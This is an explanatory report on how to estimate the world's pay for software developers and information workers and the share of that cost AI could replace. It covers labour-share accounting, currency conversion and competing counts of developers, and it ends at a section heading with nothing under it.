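# How much the world pays software developers and information workers, and how much of that cost AI could replace

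## What these estimates measure and how they are built

Estimates of how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) could replace usually start from a wage bill, the yearly total that employers pay a defined group of workers. The group may be software developers or information workers, people who mainly handle information (many sources call them knowledge workers or white-collar workers). The estimator multiplies the wage bill by one or more fractions (how much of the work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much labour it saves) to get a dollar figure. The wage bills run to trillions of dollars, so even a small fraction of one is a large sum. Two estimators who agree about what AI can do may still publish very different figures because one multiplied by fewer fractions.

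Statistical agencies supply most of the raw totals, which they produce for purposes unrelated to AI. For example, the *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, gives the purpose of its figures as tracking how output is divided between workers and owners of capital. Economists use the totals to estimate AI's effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of an economy. Companies that sell AI, and their investors, want to know the size of the market. An employer mostly wants to know how much it could save on payroll.

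### The multiplication

Written out in full, the calculation is:

> net saving = wage bill × share of pay that goes to tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where firms use it × share of labour it saves there − cost of the AI

Suppose a firm has a payroll of $1,000,000 a year, and 40% of that, or $400,000, pays for tasks that AI can do. The firm uses AI on half of these tasks by value, or $200,000 worth, and saves 60% of the labour cost on them, for a gross saving of $120,000. The AI costs $30,000 a year, of which $20,000 goes to the company that sells it and $10,000 pays for staff time to set it up and check its output. The net saving is $90,000, or 9% of payroll.

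So AI may be able to do 40% of a firm's work but save it only 9% of its payroll in the same year. If a headline gives only the 40%, readers who take it for the saving will have a figure more than four times too high.

Errors also multiply. If each of the three fractions is really a quarter higher than estimated and the AI bill stays at $30,000, the net saving rises from $90,000 to about $204,000. If each is a quarter lower, the saving falls to about $21,000. A quarter would not be a large error for any one of these fractions, but together the errors produce a tenfold range.

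*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a shorter version of the same product to estimate AI's effect on GDP from its effect on tasks. Under Hulten's theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total output roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the calculation needs only the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them. In the invented firm, AI affects 20% of the work and saves a net 45% of the cost of that work ($90,000 of $200,000), which again gives 9%.

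The most disputed fraction is what economists call exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines exposure by the working time AI could save, and reports the objection that simple averages over tasks are misleading when one task delays the others. The replaceable share is narrower because it includes only work that AI could do well enough and more cheaply, after the costs of setting it up and checking it.

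Estimators can easily apply the discount for partial time savings twice, or leave it out. If an exposure figure is already a percentage of time saved, multiplying it by the labour saved per task applies the discount a second time. If the figure only counts tasks that AI can speed up, omitting the labour saved per task treats every speed-up as full replacement. Saving time on a task also differs from completing it. A tool that drafts every letter in an office, but leaves a clerk to rewrite half of each one, may save half the clerk's time without finishing any letter on its own. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a language model to rate each task separately for the time AI could save and the part AI could complete end to end, and does not count work that a person must substantially revise as complete.

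The fraction also has to be a share of pay rather than of people. In an office with one person on $200,000 and four on $50,000, a tool that can do only the top earner's job affects 20% of the staff but half of the wage bill. Saving hours saves money only if the firm then pays for fewer hours or gives its staff work that it would otherwise have paid extra for.

The last step is to subtract the cost of the AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee a productivity gain, lists licences, subscriptions and the infrastructure for running models locally as costs, and treats them separately from whether the gain appears. Separating them is sensible, but a reader who sees only the productivity estimate will mistake a gross saving for a net one.

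### Wages, compensation and labour income

The wage bill depends on what the estimator counts as pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average cost of a full-time worker in US private industry at $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $36.97 is wages and salaries and $17.03 is benefits. At those averages, someone who works 1,900 hours a year receives $70,243 in wages and costs the employer $102,600.

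The bureau's wage figure excludes paid leave, which it counts as a benefit worth $4.40 an hour. Most employees think of holiday pay as part of their salary, and including paid leave brings the same person's salary to $78,603.

Labour compensation is everything an employer pays for an employee's work: wages, bonuses and stock, plus benefits and employer social contributions. Official definitions are similar. The OECD's *Employee compensation by activity* counts gross wages, in cash or in kind, plus employers' social contributions. *Compensation of employees* (2023), from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, also includes "imputed" contributions, which represent benefits an employer provides directly rather than through a fund.

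Employer cost can be higher than compensation, because the ILO's definition of compensation excludes taxes on the wage bill. The definition does include employers' social insurance contributions, so an American employer's Social Security contribution counts as compensation, even though most Americans call it a payroll tax.

Labour income also includes what the self-employed earn from their work. A freelancer's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on the assets in the business, and the two aren't recorded separately, so statisticians estimate the split. The World Inequality Lab (2026), a research centre, counts a flat 70% of self-employment income as pay for work. The ILO instead models what self-employed people earn relative to employees, using their sector, occupation, education and age. Leaving out the self-employed would distort comparisons between countries, since they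 are a larger share of the workforce in poorer ones.

Give the average employee above two invented additions, a $1,000 payroll tax that funds no insurance and $10,000 from a business on the side, and the measures come apart like this:

| Measure | What it includes | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Pay for hours worked | $70,243 |
| Labour compensation | Wages plus benefits and employer contributions | $102,600 |
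| Employer cost | Compensation plus the payroll tax | $103,600 |
| Labour income | Compensation plus 70% of the side income | $109,600 |

Estimators who have only wage data often mark it up to total compensation. Benefits make up 30.0% of total compensation across all private industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the right multiplier is 1.43 ($46.89 in compensation divided by $32.82 in wages). Using 1.3 treats benefits as 30% of wages and makes the estimate 9% too low.

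*AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on business tasks, prices each task by multiplying an hourly wage by the hours a qualified professional would need, then by 1.3 for the United States or 1.45 for China. The Chinese multiplier allows for statutory contributions and yearly bonuses. The American multiplier is below the national average, but it could suit some of the benchmark's roles because the true ratio varies by occupation.

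### Converting pay into dollars

The two standard ways to convert rupees, yuan and euros into one currency for a world total are market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP), which converts money by what it buys locally. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a guide to the International Comparison Program that produces PPP rates, explains PPP with an apple that sells for 50 cents in America and 60 euro cents in France. Based on apples alone, a dollar is worth €1.20, regardless of the market exchange rate. The published PPP rates extend this comparison to thousands of goods and services.

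The difference is large for poorer countries. In 2021, a dollar was worth 73.92 Indian rupees at the market rate and 20.73 at purchasing power parity (OECD, 2024). A salary of 2,000,000 rupees was worth about $27,060 at the market rate and about $96,480 at PPP, more than three and a half times as much. Economists often call the PPP amount "international dollars". Our World in Data's *What are international dollars?* (2025) shows a similar gap in India's GDP per person, which in 2023 was $2,548 at market rates and $9,160 in international dollars, both in 2021 prices.

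The gap exists because much of what people buy, such as housing, haircuts and hospital care, is not traded across borders, and its price follows local wages. Market exchange rates therefore understate the volume of goods and services that poorer economies produce.

Market exchange rates also change over time. In 2025 the average rate was 87.16 rupees to the dollar, according to *Currency Conversions* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. At that rate, an employer still paying 2,000,000 rupees was paying about $22,950, 15% less in dollars than before.

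The World Bank recommends PPP for comparing living standards or volumes of output, and market rates for measuring flows of money between countries, such as trade or investment. For comparing household incomes, it prefers a PPP based on consumer spending to the whole-economy rate above.

Employers pay for foreign AI subscriptions at market exchange rates. Suppose an American company charges $10,000 a year for a system that could do the Indian employee's job. That is 37% of the employee's salary at the 2021 market rate. Comparing the price with the PPP salary gives 10%, which is wrong because the employer cannot buy dollars at the PPP rate. Estimates of savings or sales in actual dollars should therefore use market rates, because a PPP wage bill would inflate the result.

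### Pay, value, saving and revenue

Four quantities get mixed up in this literature. At the invented firm, pay is $1,000,000. The value the firm produces is larger, say $1,500,000 after subtracting the cost of materials and bought-in services, because it has to cover profits as well as wages. The firm's net saving from AI is $90,000, and the AI seller's revenue is $20,000.

Pay is a poor guide to the value of any single piece of work. Two hours spent fixing a payment page may rescue a day's sales, and two hours spent on a report that no one reads may be worth nothing, yet both cost the same to replace. *AlphaEval* calls the output of its pricing formula both "value" and "human replacement cost", but only the second name is accurate. Wage bills also leave out work that firms have never paid anyone to do but may order if AI makes it very cheap.

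The saving also differs from economic growth. The firm avoids $120,000 of labour cost. It keeps $90,000 of that, the seller gets $20,000, and the staff who set up and check the AI get $10,000. The people whose work the firm no longer buys lose $120,000 between them. If they find nothing else to do, the money has only moved from them to others, and the economy produces no more than before. Output grows when they move to other productive work, or when the firm uses the freed hours to make more.

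The capture share is the fraction of the avoided labour cost that goes to the seller, here $20,000 out of $120,000, or 17%. Sellers often describe their prospects by total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue they would have if they won every customer in the market they define. Setting a TAM equal to a wage bill assumes that AI replaces all of the work and that employers pay the seller everything they save, which would leave employers no reason to buy.

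### Yearly and cumulative figures

A wage bill is an annual amount, and so is any saving from it. Over ten years the invented firm saves $900,000 of a $10,000,000 payroll, which is still 9%. Dividing the ten-year saving by one year's payroll of $1,000,000 would wrongly give 90%. Investors who want one number for a stream of future savings usually discount the later years. At 8% a year, ten annual savings of $90,000 are worth about $604,000 today.

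Adoption also takes time, so a phrase like "saving by year ten" can mean either the saving in that year or the total over the decade. If the firm's yearly saving grows in equal steps from $9,000 in the first year to $90,000 in the tenth, the total is $495,000, five and a half times the saving in year ten.

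## The total paid for work worldwide

In 2025 the world's workers earned about $62 trillion at market exchange rates, or about $111 trillion at purchasing power parity. Both totals cover employees and the self-employed and include benefits and employers' social contributions. Any estimate of what a smaller group earns, such as information workers, must be lower than the corresponding total.

Statisticians estimate the total paid for work worldwide by taking each country's output, estimating the percentage of it that pays for work (the labour income share), and adding up the resulting amounts. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the earnings of people who have no payslip, such as the self-employed.

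### Where pay appears in the national accounts

National accounts, a country's official record of output and income, divide GDP according to who receives the money. Take an invented country with a GDP of $100 billion, 5 million employees and 4 million self-employed people:

| Part of GDP | Who receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation of employees | Employees, and the social insurance funds their employers pay into | $40 billion |
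| Mixed income | Owners of unincorporated businesses, such as farmers, shopkeepers and freelancers | $25 billion |
| Operating surplus | Companies and their owners, before any allowance for worn-out equipment | $25 billion |
| Taxes on production and imports, minus subsidies | The government | $10 billion |

Employee compensation is 40% of GDP here. *Getting Income Shares Right* (Gollin, 2002) showed that the common shortcut of treating the rest as income from capital works badly across countries. In United Nations data for 94 countries, employee compensation ranged from 5.1% of GDP in Ghana to 77.0% in Ukraine. It was below 30% in eighteen countries, and poor countries were more likely than rich ones to have low figures.

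Gollin first checked whether farming explained the pattern, since agriculture pays little of its income as wages and makes up much of poor countries' output. He recalculated the wage shares of several dozen countries as if each had the American mix of industries. Burkina Faso's share rose from 12.9% to 39.2%, but most countries' shares changed far less. Benin's went from 16.0% to 18.8%, and Peru's from 19.7% to 21.7%. Shares also differed widely within manufacturing, where employees received 74.9% of value added in Finland and 13.2% in Ecuador.

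Self-employment explained much more. In Ghana, Bangladesh and Nigeria, 75–80% of manufacturing workers were self-employed, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. Since 1953, United Nations accounting rules have excluded self-employed people's earnings from employee compensation. The shortcut therefore counts everything a self-employed Ghanaian carpenter earns as a return on capital, even if he owns little more than a saw.

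### Splitting the income of the self-employed

The remedy is to split mixed income between labour and capital, which has long been a problem. In his encyclopedia entry *labour's share of income*, Gollin notes that Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, pointed out in 1933 that business owners' income was a mixture of wages, interest, rent and profit. Business owners' income made up about a quarter of national income in the 1920s.

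Economists have several ways to make the division, and they give quite different answers for the invented country:

| Treatment of the $25 billion of mixed income | Part counted as pay for work | Labour income share |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of it | $0 | 40.0% |
| Split it as the rest of the private economy splits (40 to 25) | $15.4 billion | 55.4% |
| Count a flat 70% | $17.5 billion | 57.5% |
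| Give each self-employed person the pay of similar employees | $19.2 billion | 59.2% |
| Count all of it | $25 billion | 65.0% |
| Give each self-employed person the average employee's pay | $32 billion | 72.0% |

The last method credits the self-employed with $7 billion more than they earned. The average employee in this country costs $8,000 a year, but many self-employed people work in trades where employees earn much less. Matching them to similar employees, at an assumed $4,800 each, produces an estimate that no longer exceeds what they earned.

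Gollin thought matching was perhaps the best approach. The economist Alwyn Young had used it in 1995 for Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, assigning self-employed people a wage based on their sector, sex, age and education. But matching needs detailed survey data and can't measure differences in business talent, so Gollin compared several adjustments. Under all of them, labour's share was between 65% and 80% in most countries and had no clear relation to how rich the country was.

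Later studies disagree. Ben Bernanke and Refet Gürkaynak got similar results with a different adjustment, according to Gollin's entry, but Daniel Ortega and Francisco Rodríguez used industrial census data and found lower labour shares in poor countries than in rich ones.

The choice of method matters in rich countries too. *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, an OECD study, matched self-employed Americans to employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, which raised the estimated US labour share by 2.5 percentage points. A change of that size in the world share would be about $3 trillion a year at market exchange rates.

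The ILO estimates that labour receives a little over half of world GDP, less than the textbook share of two-thirds. Part of the gap arises because the ILO divides labour income by the whole of GDP, including taxes on production, which neither workers nor owners receive. In the invented country, labour income of $59.2 billion is 59% of GDP but 66% of GDP without those taxes. Multiplying world GDP by two-thirds would overstate 2025 labour income by about $17 trillion.

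### How the ILO produces a world share

The ILO uses the matching method, following *The Global Labour Income Share and Distribution*, which drew on household surveys from 96 countries between 2004 and 2017. The effect of self-employment on the labour share varied greatly between countries in that study, which is a reason to distrust any flat percentage applied everywhere.

The official method note, the ILO's *Indicator* (2023), describes the steps:

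1. Take GDP and compensation of employees from each country's national accounts.
2. Estimate the labour income of the self-employed by matching, using household surveys.
3. Add that amount to compensation of employees.
4. Where a country has no usable data, predict its labour share from other economic and labour market statistics, using a regression fitted to the countries that do have data.
5. Add up labour income across all countries, add up GDP, and divide one by the other.

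The last step gives large economies more weight, so a poor estimate for a small country hardly changes the result. Data are weakest where informal work is common. More than 2 billion people, 57.8% of the world's workers, were in informal employment in 2024 (ILO, *World Employment and Social Outlook*, 2025). GDP may miss some of what they produce, according to the method note. But most of them earn little in dollars, so even a large percentage error in their pay would change the world total only modestly.

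The estimates for the most recent years also depend partly on projections. For 2024, the ILO combined its own wage data with national accounts figures from the OECD and forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). From these, it estimated that the world labour income share fell from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024.

The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* gives a newer figure for labor's share of GDP, 52.6% in 2025, down from 53.0% in 2015. The 2025 figure is 0.2 points above the earlier one for 2024, but this doesn't show that the share rose, because the ILO has probably revised the series. *Reduced inequalities* places the steepest fall in 2023, whereas the ILO's earlier edition already had the share down to 52.3% in 2022. The next update is expected in July 2027, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which republishes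 the series.

Labour's share of income has changed more within regions than worldwide. Between 2014 and 2024 it fell by 1.7 percentage points in Europe and Central Asia and by 1.3 points in the Americas, and it rose by 4.6 points in the Arab States. The ILO attributes part of the Arab increase to the collapse in oil prices that began in 2014. Cheaper oil reduces the income of well owners, so labour's share can rise even if wages don't.

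### The total in dollars

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at PPP. Multiplying each by 52.6% gives the totals at the start of this section. The same calculation for other years, using 52.6% throughout because the share moves so little, shows how quickly a total goes out of date:

| Year | Labour income at market rates | Labour income at PPP |
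|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $46 trillion | $70 trillion |
| 2021 | $52 trillion | $83 trillion |
| 2024 | $59 trillion | $104 trillion |
| 2025 | $62 trillion | $111 trillion |
| 2026 (April forecast) | $66 trillion | $117 trillion |

Each of these figures is in that year's prices, so much of the growth is inflation. The IMF has since raised its market-rate forecast. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports the October figure for 2026 as just over $128 trillion, which would make labour income about $67 trillion.

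The ILO presumably weights countries by PPP when it calculates labour's share of income, because it states world labour income in PPP dollars. That would make the share slightly wrong for the market-rate column, since rich countries have more weight at market rates. If labour's share were 5 percentage points higher in rich countries than elsewhere, the correct share for that column would be about 1 point higher, adding roughly $1.2 trillion to the 2025 total.

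An ILO calculation provides a separate check on the PPP column. The ILO found that labour income in 2024 would have been $1 trillion higher if labour's share of output had stayed at its 2014 level. If that $1 trillion is 0.6% of output, output was about $167 trillion and labour income, at 52.4% of output, was about $87 trillion, compared with $104 trillion in the table.

Most of the difference is inflation, because the ILO's figure is in constant PPP dollars, meaning the prices of a fixed earlier year. If that year is 2021, the date of the latest full international price comparison, output in 2024 was $174 trillion and labour income was $91 trillion at 2021 prices. This estimate starts from the IMF's figure of $157 trillion for PPP output in 2021 and applies its real growth rates of 3.8%, 3.3% and 3.4% for the next three years. Rounding can account for the remaining $4 trillion, since falls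 of 0.55 points and nearly 0.65 points both round to 0.6 but imply outputs of about $182 trillion and $154 trillion respectively.

The UN update gives a similar answer. It equates the fall in labour's share of output from 53.0% to 52.6% with $196 per worker at PPP, or about $0.7 trillion across 3.6 billion workers. That implies output of $176 trillion and labour income of $93 trillion in 2025. The $93 trillion and $111 trillion figures may therefore be the same pay in different years' prices.

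### The round totals in circulation

Discussions of AI often use rounder numbers, typically $44 trillion, $50 trillion or $60 trillion. Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, said when it launched in April 2025 that workers earn around $60 trillion a year worldwide and around $18 trillion in the United States. Its world total is close to the 2024 figure for world labour income, which was $59 trillion at market exchange rates under the ILO's broad definition, including benefits and the income of the self-employed.

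Its US figure of $18 trillion looks a little high. That would be 55% of the $32.64 trillion that the IMF forecasts for US output in 2026, and a larger share of output in 2024 or 2025. The figure must be for total labour income or something close to it, since wages alone would come to much less.

The two lower totals are harder to identify, because each could be an older figure or a recent one with narrower coverage. The $50 trillion total is close to labour income in 2021, and the $44 trillion total is slightly below the 2018 level. But if the self-employed earn a fifth of the world's labour income, leaving them out reduces the 2025 total from $62 trillion to about $50 trillion. If employers' contributions and benefits are 12% of what remains, leaving those out as well gives about $44 trillion.

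These differences affect any estimate calculated as a share of the total. If AI saved 10% of the world's pay, the saving would be $4.4 trillion using a total of $44 trillion, $6.2 trillion using the full 2025 total, and $11.1 trillion at PPP. None of the three round totals is a PPP figure for any recent year, since PPP labour income had already reached $70 trillion in 2018.

### Where the money is

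At market exchange rates, workers in rich countries earn most of the world's pay. The IMF's growth figures allow a rough estimate of their share. In 2025, output grew by 1.9% in advanced economies and by 4.4% in the rest of the world. The IMF's world average was 3.4% with countries weighted by PPP and 2.9% with market exchange rates. These averages imply that advanced economies produce about 40% of world output at PPP and about 60% at market rates. If labour's share of output is similar everywhere, workers in advanced economies earn about $37 trillion of the $62 trillion paid for work worldwide.

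The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and China about a sixth, according to the October forecasts that Voronoi reports. Together with Germany and Japan, they produce roughly half.

The $62 trillion total averages about $17,000 for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers. The average full-time worker in US private industry costs an employer about $102,600, six times as much. Almost half of the world's workers are self-employed, and about 40% do farm work or elementary jobs such as cleaning and labouring. Most of the world's work is therefore in poorer countries when measured by number of workers, but in richer countries when measured in dollars.

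### The American labour share

The US labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Roytburg, *'I don't think there's a floor'*, Fortune, 2026). It is close to the ILO's 52.6% for the world only by coincidence.

The American series comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity statistics and covers only the nonfarm business sector, while the ILO divides by the whole of GDP. The business sector excludes government, where nearly all the value added is pay, which lowers labor's share. It also excludes the rent that national accountants assume homeowners pay themselves, which raises the share because that rent is part of GDP but involves almost no paid work. The bureau assumes the self-employed earn the average hourly compensation of employees in their sector, while the ILO bases their earnings on those of similar employees. The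 bureau's figure is also for a single quarter.

For these reasons, multiplying US GDP by 52.8% doesn't give American labour income, even though the result, about $17 trillion for 2026, is plausible. The series is better for tracking changes over time, because its definition stays the same from quarter to quarter.

The record low is also weak evidence that AI is already replacing paid work. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom. He credited them to older automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. He thinks the share could keep falling and sees no reason for it to stop at 50%. A fall from 52.8% to 50% would move 2.8% of the sector's output from workers to owners, but total pay could still rise if output grew by more than about 6%.

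## How many software developers there are

Estimates of the number of software developers worldwide in 2025 range from 20.8 million to 48.4 million. The wage bill for software is the number of developers multiplied by their average pay, so the choice of estimate alone could more than double it. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a developer. The highest estimate includes students, hobbyists and people who assemble apps without writing code, while the lowest covers only people in coding occupations.

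Three companies publish these counts. JetBrains makes programming tools, and SlashData and Evans Data sell market research to firms that want to reach developers. Students are worth counting for these businesses because they may later choose programming tools, but they are not yet paid as developers.

### SlashData

SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) starts with employment statistics from the United States and the European Union and the number of accounts on two sites: GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and Stack Overflow, where they ask and answer questions. It combines these with the firm's own survey, which reaches more than 10,000 developers each time. SlashData uses the survey to estimate where developers live, and doesn't extend the American and European job statistics to other regions.

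The result for early 2025 was 47.2 million developers, of whom 36.5 million were professionals and 10.7 million amateurs. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* raises the total to 48.4 million for the third quarter of 2025. People sometimes quote that as a 2026 figure because the company repeated it in March 2026, in *14 software developer trends & insights you need to know* (Georgakopoulos, 2026). The total for the first quarter of 2026 is probably about 51 million, because *There are 19.9M Cloud Native Developers in Q1 2026* (Bollmann-Dodd, 2026) estimates that 19.9 million developers use cloud native methods, roughly 39% of the world's total.

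SlashData counts anyone involved in software projects "in any capacity" as a developer, so even its count of professionals is broad. In survey results from Developer Nation, SlashData's developer community, 36.2% of developers were purely professional and another 41.2% were professionals who also coded as hobbyists or students. Together these groups make up 77% of developers, which matches SlashData's 36.5 million professionals out of 47.2 million developers, so the professional total includes students with some paid work. Excluding the whole 41.2% would be wrong, though, because many of them presumably have full-time jobs and also code as a hobby.

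American job statistics suggest that the total for professional developers is too high to use in calculating a wage bill. SlashData estimates that North America has about 9.5 million developers, or 7.3 million professionals if the worldwide share of 77% applies there. In 2025, 6.7 million people in the United States worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which include help-desk staff and actuaries. Adding Canada in proportion to its population brings the total to about 7.5 million. This is close to SlashData's figure for professional developers alone, even though much of this workforce doesn't develop software. Either many of SlashData's professionals have some other occupation, or its estimate is too high.

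### JetBrains

JetBrains' *Data Playground* gives 20.8 million professional developers in 2025, up from 17.3 million in 2022. The company's method note describes a calculation that starts from official statistics:

1. Take the number of people in coding occupations from each country's labour statistics, or from a body such as Eurostat.
2. Divide it by the country's population to get a density of developers.
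3. Extend the density to the current year along a straight line, or hold it constant if the latest data are old.
4. For a country with no data, use a density near the bottom of the range for its region (the 10th percentile).
5. Multiply the density by the United Nations estimate of the country's current population.

Suppose a country had 50 million people and 200,000 developers in 2022, a density of 0.40%. If the density has been rising by 0.02 percentage points a year, the model's estimate for 2025 is 0.46%. With a population of 51 million by then, that gives about 235,000 developers.

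Because of the third step, a hiring slump will not show up in the estimates until national statistics record it. The fourth step may suit countries that have few developers as well as few statistics, but it undercounts developers in any country that is typical of its region.

JetBrains leaves out students and hobbyists because it lacks the data to count them. When it tested the model on past years, the forecasts were off by 14% on average. An error of that size in the world total would give a range of about 18 million to 24 million, although errors in different countries should partly cancel out.

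That range doesn't cover the choice of occupations to count, which can matter more. According to JetBrains' *Global Developer Population Reaches 19.6 Million in 2024* (2025), the company raised its estimate for 2023 from 13.4 million developers to 18.2 million. It had brought in new data and added testers and data scientists, whom it previously couldn't separate from people who don't code. Comparing the old figure for 2023 with the new one for 2024 would show growth of 46% instead of 8%.

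JetBrains also runs a large survey, but uses it mainly to divide its total by programming language, age and role. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) weighted 24,534 responses to match the company's existing estimates of how many professionals each region has. SlashData uses its survey to help set its counts, so a change in whom the survey reaches could look like growth. SlashData's count for Greater China rose from 2.4 million to 5.8 million in three years, while JetBrains' count for China rose from 3.0 million to 3.9 million in five. Worldwide, SlashData's count of professionals grew by 67% between early 2022 and early 2025, and JetBrains' by 20% between 2022 and 2025. SlashData's growth would mean that employers found 15 million new professionals in three years, which seems unlikely, so JetBrains' slower growth is more believable.

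SlashData's total for early 2025 is 26.4 million higher than JetBrains' figure for that year. Amateurs account for 10.7 million of the difference. The other 15.7 million are people SlashData considers professionals but JetBrains doesn't count.

### Evans Data

Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives an undated worldwide total of 27 million developers. According to the company's *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025), it estimates the number in each country by running published data through its own computer model, then uses its survey to estimate which technologies those developers use. An older edition's inputs included World Bank data, the CIA World Factbook and the US Census, according to Fierce Network's *Evans Data mobile developers now number 8.7 million worldwide*.

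Evans Data's count of 27 million seems to cover only professional developers. An older press release from the firm, *Worldwide Professional Developer Population of 24 Million Projected to Grow*, describes the count that way, and the firm recruits professional developers for its survey panel. But it doesn't publish a list of occupations or explain how it treats people who code part-time. It also says the report shows each country's "capacity" to produce developers, which may differ from the number employers pay. Outsiders can't tell whether the count is higher than JetBrains' because of a wider definition or a different model.

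| | SlashData | JetBrains | Evans Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published total | 48.4 million (third quarter of 2025) | 20.8 million (2025) | 27 million (undated) |
| Main basis | Online accounts, US and EU job statistics, own survey | National labour statistics | Published country data and a private model |
| Students and hobbyists | Included | Excluded | Apparently excluded |
| Testers and data scientists | Included | Included since the 2024 revision | Not stated |
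| People who code as part of another job | Included | Excluded, unless their occupation is on the list | Not stated |
| Part-time developers | One person each | One person each, where national statistics do the same | Not stated |

### The official definitions

Many countries classify jobs by ISCO-08, the ILO's international list of occupations. Its group 251, "software and applications developers and analysts", covers people who "plan, design, write, test, provide advice on and improve information technology systems" (reproduced in World of Taxonomy's *251 Software and Applications Developers and Analysts*). A copy of the list from the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics shows five subgroups: systems analysts (2511), software developers (2512), web and multimedia developers (2513), applications programmers (2514) and everyone else in the group (2519). Database and network staff are in group 252.

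The American classification also has a software group with five occupations, but it puts systems analysts elsewhere. Adding the 519,530 systems analysts to the software group would raise the US total by 24%, from 2.15 million to 2.67 million.

The two main American surveys also disagree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports what employers say about their staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* reports what households say about their own work. Their figures for 2025 are:

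| Occupation and US code | Employer survey (May) | Household survey (yearly average) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers (15-1251) | 92,230 | 381,000 |
| Software developers (15-1252) | 1,687,890 | 2,254,000 |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers (15-1253) | 186,740 | 72,000 |
| Web developers (15-1254) | 70,190 | 66,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers (15-1255) | 113,330 | 69,000 |
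| Total | 2,150,380 | 2,842,000 |

The household total is 32% higher, probably because the household survey includes freelancers and the employer survey omits them. Differences in coverage explain most of the gap for California's workforce as a whole, according to Chmura's *Which Occupation Data Should I Trust*, which compares over 18.7 million workers in census data with just under 17.0 million in the employer survey.

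For software developers, though, self-employment explains very little of the gap between the two surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* uses employment projections that include the self-employed, and counts 1,717,800 software developers in 2025. That is about 30,000 more than the employer survey's total, while the household survey's total is 566,000 more. Second jobs don't explain the gap either. The employer survey counts full- and part-time jobs, so it counts someone with two developer jobs twice, which should make its total higher.

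Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how people describe their work. *Occupation inflation in the Current Population Survey* (Fisher and Houseworth, 2013) found that respondents to the household survey tend to report more skilled and better-paid occupations than the ones they hold. The 2025 figures fit that pattern. The household survey has about 430,000 fewer people than the employer survey in computer support, network architecture and systems administration, and about 690,000 more in the software group. Some testers may also call themselves software engineers.

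Inflated job titles can't fully explain the difference, since the household survey counts four times as many programmers as the employer survey, and programmers earn less than software developers. It also counts about 1.45 million more people in computer and mathematical occupations overall. Employers may classify some of these people under management or engineering.

The employer survey is the better starting point for a wage bill because it collects pay and job counts from the same employers. Freelancers' earnings need to be added if the total is to cover labour income. Other sources give figures in between. For example, Data USA's *Software developers* gives a figure of 2.02 million software developers in 2024, excluding the other four occupations.

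JetBrains' estimate of 2.9 million US developers in 2024 is reasonably consistent with both surveys. Its list of US occupations also includes database staff, statisticians, operations research analysts and data scientists, but not interface designers. The occupations on that list total 2.6 million people in the employer survey and about 3.6 million in the household survey.

### Who counts as a developer

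Testers are the easiest of the doubtful cases to settle. The American classification puts them in the software group, and World of Taxonomy's *2519 Software and Applications Developers and Analysts Not Elsewhere Classified* lists several kinds of tester under the last part of group 251. Employers pay them to help produce working software, so they belong in the wage bill.

Data scientists are harder to place, because they usually write code to analyse data rather than to build a product. American statistics put them under mathematical occupations, and ISCO-08 has no separate group for them. Including the 262,440 data scientists in the employer survey would add 12% to the US software group. Either choice is defensible, but if they are included here, they have to be left out of any separate total for other information workers.

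American statistics count engineering managers who spend their time on hiring, budgets and meetings as computer and information systems managers. The employer survey counts 670,570 people in that occupation, though many run IT departments rather than software teams. Including all of them would add 31% to the software group. Engineering managers belong in an estimate of what it costs to produce software, but not in one of what employers pay for coding and testing. People who both manage and code are harder to classify. Of the roughly 2.8 million Indian developers on JetBrains' dashboard, 483,000 gave team leader as one of their roles.

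A biologist who spends a quarter of her time writing analysis scripts is classified as a biologist in official statistics but might be counted as a professional developer in SlashData's estimates. In a wage bill, she should count as a quarter of a developer. The United States has about 1.5 million employees in life, physical and social science occupations. If they spent a tenth of their hours coding, that would equal the work of about 147,000 full-time developers, or 7% of the software group. Counting each of them as a whole developer would add 69% to that group.

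Some office workers now build software with AI agents, which can write and run a program from a plain description. A statistical agency would still count an accountant who makes an expense tracker this way as an accountant, but SlashData's definition is broad enough to include her as a developer. SlashData already counts people who use visual tools to build software with little or no code. Their number rose from 5 million in 2022 to almost 9 million in 2025, though some of them also write code.

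The accountant's salary is already in the wage bill for accountants, so counting her as a developer would count it twice. It would also distort any estimate of what AI could save. As AI made software easier to build, more people would be counted as developers, and the estimated cost of the work AI could replace would rise even if employers were paying no more for software.

### The count to use for a wage bill

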